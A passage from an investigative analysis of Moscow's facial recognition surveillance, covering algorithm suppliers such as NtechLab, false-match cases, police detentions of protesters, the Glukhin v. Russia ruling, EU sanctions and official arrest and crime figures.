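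NtechLab's software runs on every connected camera, but its score could determine most alerts or hardly any, depending on this choice. So an outsider who knows only that the city's system flagged someone cannot tell whose algorithm was responsible.

### What a second algorithm can and cannot fix

An invented example can illustrate the possible gain. Suppose 1,000,000 people pass the cameras in a day and five of them are on the watchlist. One algorithm raises a false alert for one in every 100,000 passers-by and finds 80% of the wanted people. Police get ten false alerts and four true ones, so 29% of the alerts are true.

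Now suppose the system sends an alert only when a second algorithm also finds a match, and that the second algorithm repeats a fifth of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the true ones. That leaves two false alerts and an average of 3.6 true ones, so 64% of the alerts are true. However, the system now finds 72% of the wanted people instead of 80%.

The result depends mostly on how often the second algorithm makes the same mistakes as the first:

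| Invented case | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Second algorithm repeats a fifth of the false alerts | 2 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Second algorithm repeats half of them | 5 | 3.6 | 42% |
| Second algorithm repeats all of them | 10 | 3.6 | 26% |

The two algorithms will make some of the same errors, because a stranger who closely resembles a wanted man will tend to trigger false alerts from both. If their errors were unrelated, the second would repeat only about one in 100,000 of the first one's false alerts, and false alerts would practically disappear. A poor photograph on the watchlist affects all four algorithms in Moscow, and so does a blurred crop, because they all receive it from the same detector. If the detector misses a face, none of the algorithms can match it. A third and a fourth algorithm help only to the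 extent that they fail on different faces, and the DIT has published no figures on that.

The invented rate of one false alert per 100,000 people is consistent with NtechLab's claims. The company told IPVM in 2021 that its products made one false positive per billion comparisons, which works out at one false alert per 100,000 passers-by for a watchlist of 10,000 templates. NtechLab did not say how many wanted people the software would miss at that setting. Former employees were less confident about very long watchlists, and told Wired that using the system to catch draft evaders would be technically difficult because it would produce too many false positives.

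The documented false matches come from other systems. Sergey Mezhuyev told Roskomsvoboda that police detained, searched and fingerprinted him in the Moscow metro in October 2020 after the camera system there matched him with a wanted man. He said the picture on file was only a rough composite sketch. The officers admitted the mistake but warned him that his troubles would continue until they found the right man. Several algorithms could all make the same mistake when matching faces to a sketch.

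A month later, a security officer at a shopping mall stopped Anton Leushin and said facial recognition had identified him as a thief. Leushin said he spent six hours under interrogation before he could prove his alibi. Human Rights Watch, which reports both cases, does not link the mall's cameras to the city's system.

In a more recent case, police detained the rock musician Dmitry Galyanskikh at Moscow Station, a railway station in St Petersburg, after a facial recognition system mistook him for the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, according to Meduza's *St. Petersburg facial recognition system mistakes rock musician for Ukrainian journalist* (2026). None of the three cases provides an error rate for the DIT's four algorithms, but they show that officers may detain somebody before checking the match.

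### The metro and the roads

The metro's cameras belong to a separate system, Sfera ("Sphere"), which the city's transport department runs. The metro also bought its own equipment. In July 2020 it published a 1.4 billion ruble ($20 million) contract for cameras and software in about 1,500 cars, a quarter of its fleet, according to The Moscow Times. The order covered 12,300 cameras and 398 servers, or about 31 cameras per server. The estimate for the DIT's one known server contract is far higher, at about 400 cameras per server, so the DIT contract probably covered only some of the city's connected cameras.

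Sources differ by a year and a half on when Sfera started. The Wired article gives March 2019, while the Moscow Department of Transport's *Moscow Metro's video analytics system helped to detect 1032 people* (2021) gives September 2020. The later date is better for regular operation, because the department runs the system and Mayor Sobyanin had announced in advance that recognition would cover the whole metro from 1 September, as TASS reported. The metro had been testing facial recognition since March 2018, according to one of the system's developers cited by The Moscow Times, so Wired's date may refer to a stage in those tests.

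Sfera's algorithm suppliers are harder to identify. Masri reports that a 2021 city news release said the metro had deployed algorithms from Tevian, NtechLab and VisionLabs. In December 2022 the transport department stated that Sfera used VisionLabs technology. VisionLabs told Wired that it supplied the metro only with Face Pay, which lets passengers pay the fare by showing their face, and Nazarkin told Reuters he was not aware of any other use there. The department is more believable, since it knows what it runs. But Nazarkin may have been sincere, because a company that sells through an intermediary may not learn where its software is used. Synesis also has a page about the Moscow metro on its website, so Kipod may also have been involved.

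NtechLab told Reuters that as of 2022 the metro no longer used its technology, but it would not discuss the rest of the city, citing a non-disclosure agreement. Many of the best-documented detentions of government critics took place at metro gates. If NtechLab's statement is true, the metro detentions after it left are evidence about Sfera and its remaining suppliers, but provide little evidence about what NtechLab's software did on the DIT's cameras.

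Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, told President Putin on 7 August 2023 that "all surveillance cameras have been equipped with the NtechLab system", according to The Kremlin's *Meeting with CEO of Rostec State Corporation Sergei Chemezov* (2023). He was talking about Russian cities in general while presenting his corporation's achievements. Taken literally, the claim contradicts NtechLab's own account of the metro, and it could be true of the DIT's network only if every network camera had become a connected camera. NtechLab's algorithm probably did process the video from all of the DIT's connected cameras, alongside the algorithms of three other companies.

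Meanwhile, the city was buying a third set of cameras for its roads. In 2021 Maxima Telecom, which had supplied servers for the launch, won a contract from the Moscow Traffic Management Center for 2,000 cameras with object detection and face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Maxima Telecom win $13.5M contract to deploy face biometric cameras*. The first stage cost 1 billion rubles, or 500,000 per camera. Rival bids of 200 million rubles failed to meet the tender criteria. The cameras were to be installed in three stages until December 2023 and send 4K video to city hall's servers. A later data centre, which would use a neural network to analyse the video, would cost another 4 to 5 billion rubles.

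NtechLab co-founder Artem Kukharenko commented on the plan in the newspaper Kommersant, but Biometric Update does not report that the company was involved. The road cameras could still become part of the DIT's system, since their video goes to the same city government.

### Who owns NtechLab

Rostec was only ever reported to hold a minority stake in NtechLab, though Chemezov spoke of the company's product as Rostec's own. A Cypriot holding company, N-Tech.Lab Ltd, owns NtechLab. Registry documents examined in *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) list eight shareholders in the holding company. One is Investco, a Russian company that belongs to Alexander Nazarov, who was general director of Rostec's investment arm, RT Business Development, until December 2022.

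This may explain why reports disagree about Rostec's stake, which was 12.5% in 2019. Wired wrote in February 2023 that Rostec "previously owned" a minority stake, while Meduza's *These wonderful cameras* (2024) still described NtechLab as partially owned by Rostec. If Rostec's shares passed to Investco, Wired could be right about formal ownership and Meduza about ownership in practice. But this is a guess, because Carlson and colleagues do not say how Investco got its shares.

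The shareholders also include foreign governments and private investors. One company ultimately belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and another shareholder is a fund based in Saudi Arabia. The ownership of a Cypriot company can be traced to a fund connected to the businessman Ruben Vardanyan. The beneficiaries of two more shareholders, one of them registered in the British Virgin Islands, are unclear.

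In 2020, NtechLab announced a $15 million investment from Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and a Russian state fund. Wired attributes $13 million to the Russian Direct Investment Fund alone and dates that investment to September 2020. People familiar with NtechLab's internal discussions told Wired that its managers talked in 2021 about moving the company abroad, but that the investors resisted because there were lucrative government contracts in Russia. The founders later left and gave up their shares.

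### Suppliers since 2024

The two-year maintenance contracts from 2022 would have run out in about 2024, and there is little evidence of what replaced them. Meduza wrote in March 2024 that Moscow's surveillance system used NtechLab's technology, but did not mention the other three companies or a new contract. According to Carlson and colleagues, leaked budgets from the same period show that the presidential administration planned to spend more than 80 million rubles a year on NtechLab licences for a separate federal platform.

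Later news about NtechLab concerns other customers. In July 2025 the company said it had successfully tested a security system at one of Moscow's four airports, The Moscow Times reported. *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (www1.ru, 2026) calls the company a key asset of Rostec and reports that its FindFace Multi software was running in 77 Russian regions by May 2026. The article lists 1,400 cameras for Novosibirsk Oblast but does not mention Moscow's DIT.

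## 2021 to 2026: police use, legal responses and the size of the network

On 21 April 2021 thousands of people marched through central Moscow in support of the jailed opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Police let the march go ahead without the mass arrests they had made at protests that winter. Four days later officers woke Artem Pugachev, a student, in his dormitory and took him to a police station. In court he saw the evidence against him, a recording from an ordinary city camera. It showed a stream of people passing and froze when he turned his face to the lens. The court sentenced him to ten days in detention.

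OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors political repression in Russia, opens its report *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) with Pugachev's case. The group recorded at least 454 detentions "after the event" in 2021, when police came for people days or months after a protest. The April rally accounted for 363 of them. The count covers 17 cities, so it is not a figure for Moscow, and it does not show how the police found each person.

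OVD-Info relies mainly on the number of detentions to infer that police used facial recognition. In earlier years police had sometimes tracked down well-known activists whom they could recognise by sight, but now they were detaining people with no public profile. This is good evidence that police used the technology widely, but much weaker evidence that they used it to identify any one person, because officers also worked from their own footage, Telegram channels and social media.

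Even so, the police did not pursue most of the marchers. Officials estimated that about 6,000 people attended the April rally in Moscow, and the city's courts received more than 180 cases in the following week, equivalent to about 3% of those attending. Either the software recognised few of the faces, or the police pursued only some of the people it recognised.

### What the case files contain

At least 164 people who contacted OVD-Info about the April rally said police or judges had cited photos or video of them, and 125 had seen this material. Few documents mention facial recognition. OVD-Info found only six first-instance rulings from 2021 under the main protest article that refer to anything like it, and the defence had raised the subject in four of those.

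Another seven rulings mention PARSIV, a search module in the DIT's video storage centre. Moscow police wrote in 2019 that PARSIV made it quicker to search archived video and helped them identify people using the cameras at apartment entrances. These cases therefore involve the city system, and probably retrospective search rather than live alerts. Police used PARSIV to establish that Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, had been at a rally on 23 January 2021. The police report gives a similarity score of 77.87%, although he was wearing a medical mask.

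Different algorithms score similarity on different scales, and how strongly a score suggests a match depends on how many other faces the software searched. The 78% score therefore does not mean there was a 78% chance that the pictures showed the same man. Ekaterina Abashina, the Roskomsvoboda lawyer, told OVD-Info that no rule sets a minimum similarity score for the police to act.

The algorithm's name also appears in Ivanov's file and some other screenshots, but OVD-Info does not repeat it in its text. Unlike a mention of PARSIV alone, the name could link one company's software to an arrest.

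The comparison photos came from passports (including expired ones), city social cards and social networks. Only 16 of the 164 people had been photographed at a police station during an earlier detention, so having no record with the police gave little protection.

Police released 33 of the 164 people without filing a report. Sometimes the video would not play, and sometimes officers could not match the person in front of them to the person on the screen. They took one man off a train, could not identify him with certainty in four videos, and let him go after he wrote a statement denying that he had attended the rally. The 33 cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, since some of these people may well have been there.

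A few judges also had doubts. Between January and 20 July 2021, Moscow courts returned ten cases with signs of facial recognition to the police and closed six others, though a single judge in Zelenograd closed all six on one day. One judge at the Perovsky District Court wrote that the material proved only that "passers-by are walking on the sidewalk". But appeal courts almost always upheld convictions.

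An officer of the Center for Combating Extremism testified in one case that the DIT had sent the footage of 21 April together with a list of possible protesters. In the lawsuits of 2019 and 2020, the DIT's defence had been that it only compared nameless pictures. If the officer was right, it did more than that. The Moscow City Court nonetheless accepted the same defence again in May 2021.

The DIT's website listed a storage period of five days for cameras at entrances and in courtyards, and 30 days for those in crowded places. The 30-day period may explain how a seller could offer Anna Kuznetsova a month's record of her movements in 2020. The two officers in her case pleaded guilty and were fined 10,000 and 20,000 rubles, about as much as she had paid for the search.

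### Detentions in the metro

Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, attended the protest of 23 January 2021 and said he was there as an observer. On 2 February, police detained him at Krylatskoye metro station. According to the police report, a system called "Face Control" on a ticket gate had identified him as a person under monitoring for breaking the rules on protests. This was live facial recognition by the metro's system, not the DIT's. The passage OVD-Info quotes from the police report does not name NtechLab or any other supplier. Zalishchak told Carlson and colleagues that he received 15 days in prison.

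Masri reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for Reuters and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Many of these people are probably also among OVD-Info's 454, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Even without facial recognition, a camera can play an important role in a case if an officer watches the recording.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began using facial recognition to stop people before they could protest. Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, had stood alone on Pushkin Square with an anti-war poster. A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest, released him, and detained him again on his way home. They detained him again in June, August and September, and he then left the country.

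Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. Seven said the officers told them the purpose was to keep them from protesting, and at least 12 signed an undertaking not to protest or an acknowledgement of a warning.

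These accounts depend largely on what police officers chose to tell people, but other evidence supports them. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, said the officer who stopped him seconds after he entered the metro had about ten pictures of him on a handheld device, apparently taken by metro cameras on different dates. A January 2023 ruling by Moscow's Nikulinsky District Court records two officers' testimony about a detention in August 2022. They testified that a Sfera operator had texted them that a woman on the system's list "for participation in a rally" had entered Novoperedelkino station.

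OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in the metro in 2022, on national holidays and at other tense moments such as the mobilisation in September. Masri gives no separate number for Russia Day, 12 June. The evidence suggests that these detentions involved Sfera, which NtechLab says was no longer using NtechLab software.

In one of the interviews, Luba Krutenko, an architect, said a police officer told her by phone that they could check the camera at her building's entrance to see whether she was at home. That would be one of the city's own cameras, on the DIT's network, but an officer could do this by watching the video, without facial recognition.

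Police used facial recognition again to arrest mourners after Navalny's funeral in Moscow on 1 March 2024. Carlson and colleagues report that OVD-Info found 19 such cases. They attribute the arrests to the surveillance system that uses NtechLab's software, but the evidence they cite does not identify the cameras or the algorithm.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The leading judgment on these practices concerns a 2019 arrest in the metro, before Sfera went into regular operation. On 23 August that year, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. By 26 August the unit had his name and address, and on 30 August police arrested him at a metro station. He said the police told him that facial recognition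 cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 rubles for not giving advance notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

No document proved that the police had used facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether they had used it first to identify Glukhin from the Telegram pictures and then to find him in the metro. On the first use, the Court noted that the pictures contained nothing that identified him, yet the police had named him in less than two days and had not explained in their report how they did so. On the second, it relied on Glukhin's account of what the officers said. It also read the government's reference to a decree on metro cameras that detect and identify "target persons" as an implicit admission.

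The judges accepted that the police had used facial recognition, partly because the government did not answer their direct questions about both alleged uses. They also took into account that Russian law does not require police to record their use of the technology, which made it hard for Glukhin to prove they had used it, and that OVD-Info had documented many similar cases.

An officer might instead have recognized Glukhin, or an informant might have named him. But only the government could say how the police had found him, and it offered neither explanation. The inference that they used facial recognition seems fair for deciding whether the state had violated his rights. It does not establish whose software they used, and the judgment does not mention NtechLab.

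On 4 July 2023 the Court unanimously found two violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, including one of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Glukhin's protest had been peaceful and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts had given no sufficient reason for punishing it beyond the missing notice.

The other violation was of the right to respect for private life, under Article 8. Russian law allowed the police to collect evidence on minor offences, so the measures had some legal basis. But the judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law, which did not limit the purposes of facial recognition or the people it could target. The government had not pointed to any authorisation procedure or supervision. The judges considered the technology particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for its live use. The data also revealed Glukhin's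 political opinions, which have special protection. The judges found that an unannounced one-man protest fell far short of justifying the measures.

The judgment is hard to reconcile with the DIT's argument in the Moscow courts that matching faces does not involve personal data. The European Court of Human Rights treated the extraction of biometric data from Glukhin's pictures as processing of his personal data and made no exception for matching without names.

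In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Court expressly left open whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024) reads the ruling as prohibiting blanket use against protesters unless there are detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrariness. I would give the facts more weight than Cocito does, because the Court found the measures unnecessary in Glukhin's case even while assuming they had a legitimate aim.

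The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, but the Court still had jurisdiction over events before that date. The Russian government had stopped corresponding with the Court about the case in March 2022.

### Sanctions and the founders' break with NtechLab

Sixteen days after the judgment, the EU put NtechLab on its human rights sanctions list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) states that NtechLab had cooperated with the DIT in developing Moscow's facial recognition system. It also states that the DIT passed data from the system to the Moscow police, who used it to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists, and to track down men evading the draft. The EU concluded that NtechLab was responsible for "providing technical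 or material support for serious human rights violations".

The same regulation lists Tevian on almost identical grounds, along with the DIT, the Moscow police and Elektronnaya Moskva, which organised tenders for the software. It does not list VisionLabs, although the city used its algorithm too. The Council of the European Union accuses NtechLab of helping to build the system. The accusation does not depend on showing that NtechLab's algorithm led to an arrest, and the Council does not cite such a case.

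Masri reports that the United States sanctioned Synesis, the Belarusian supplier, after the 2022 invasion, on the grounds that Russian and Belarusian authorities were using its video surveillance system to persecute protesters. According to Carlson and colleagues, US sanctions also cover a Russian state-owned fund that invested in NtechLab.

Before the EU listing, an NtechLab spokesperson gave Masri the company's main defence, which was that customers manage the software independently. This may be true, and it would explain why the company could not say whom the police had put on a watchlist, but it does not rebut a charge of providing support. NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian did not respond to Masri's questions about another list, on which Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation had named their chief executives and founders as people who should be sanctioned.

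NtechLab's founders had broken with the company by then. They said they had signed an anti-war petition, and Artem Kukharenko told Reuters it had become clear that the country was "moving towards a disaster". He later wrote to Carlson and colleagues that the founders had cut all ties and were no longer shareholders, and that NtechLab had forbidden its employees to communicate with them after their anti-war statement. Kukharenko can therefore speak about the design of the early system but has no inside knowledge of how the company has worked since the founders left.

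### The official figures

The city justifies the cameras by citing arrests and missing people found. On 26 November 2026 the Mayor of Moscow, Sergei Sobyanin, said that since 2021 police had used facial recognition to detain more than 18,600 people on the federal wanted list and to find more than 2,300 missing people. That is roughly 3,150 detentions a year, or nine a day, compared with six in two months during the early trial.

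In August he had said that more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list had been detained in the past year with the help of Sfera, which 60 Russian regions were using by then, according to Vesti's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. The two figures are compatible because the November figure comes from a presentation of Moscow's own services and covers almost six years, while the August figure covers one year and all of Sfera, including regions outside Moscow. It is unclear whether the 18,600 include detentions in the Moscow metro, so the figures may overlap, and their ratio would not measure growth.

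I find it plausible that the system catches thousands of wanted people a year, because the network is large and people on the watchlist have to travel around the city. Retrospective search also suits missing-person cases, because relatives can usually supply a good photograph. The totals don't show how many matches were false, how many of the people caught police would have found anyway, or what offences they were wanted for. People on a wanted list may not have been convicted of anything, though Vesti calls all 30,000 "criminals".

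In August, while leading the election list of the ruling party, United Russia, Mayor Sobyanin said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries in Moscow had fallen "tens of times" in recent years. He gave most of the credit to the police, but said they could not have coped in so large a city without modern technology. In November he told President Putin that crime had fallen tens of times as a result of the camera and facial recognition system, and Putin agreed that it "really helps a lot".

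A tenfold fall is a drop of 90%, and a twentyfold fall is a drop of 95%. Sobyanin gave neither a starting year nor the number of crimes. The DIT had connected only a few thousand cameras before 2020, so facial recognition can hardly explain any earlier decline. Ordinary video, number-plate readers and better anti-theft devices could all have reduced car theft without facial recognition.

A proper test would compare each type of crime before and after January 2020, in Moscow and in similar cities that adopted the technology later. If the cameras reduced crime, it should have fallen faster in Moscow than in those cities after the launch, especially near the new connected cameras. Neither Sobyanin nor Putin offered such a comparison. The cameras may well have reduced some crimes, but there is no good evidence that they reduced them tenfold.

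### How many cameras

Neither of Sobyanin's 2026 statements came with a number of cameras. The most recent total here is for 2022, from the Glukhin judgment:

| Date | Network cameras | Connected cameras | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160,000 | More than 3,000 | DIT, cited by Masri |
| Autumn 2017 | 170,000 | Not given | Star Tribune |
| Mid-2019 | 167,000 | Not given | The Moscow Times |
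| 2019 | Not given | 1,500 video streams | MISIS |
| December 2019 | Not given | About 3,000 | Meduza |
| February 2020 | Not given | 105,000 | DIT |
| March 2020 | 170,000 | About 100,000 | Loguinova-Yakovleva |
| September 2020 | About 175,000 | All of them | European Court of Human Rights |
| 2022 | More than 220,000 | No separate figure | European Court of Human Rights |

The network grew by about a quarter between 2020 and 2022. The number of cameras connected to the facial recognition software is less certain. If all 175,000 were connected by September 2020, the city had added some 70,000 since February, including many that the DIT's deputy head had described as too far away to pick out a person in a crowd. The software may have received video from all of them, but it cannot have recognised faces equally well on each.

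The judgment also gives a total of just over 3,500 cameras for May 2017, which cannot be right for the whole network. These were probably only the latest additions. OVD-Info, citing the same announcement on the mayor's website, describes the 3,500 as cameras connected to the city's storage centre, more than 1,600 of them at apartment entrances.
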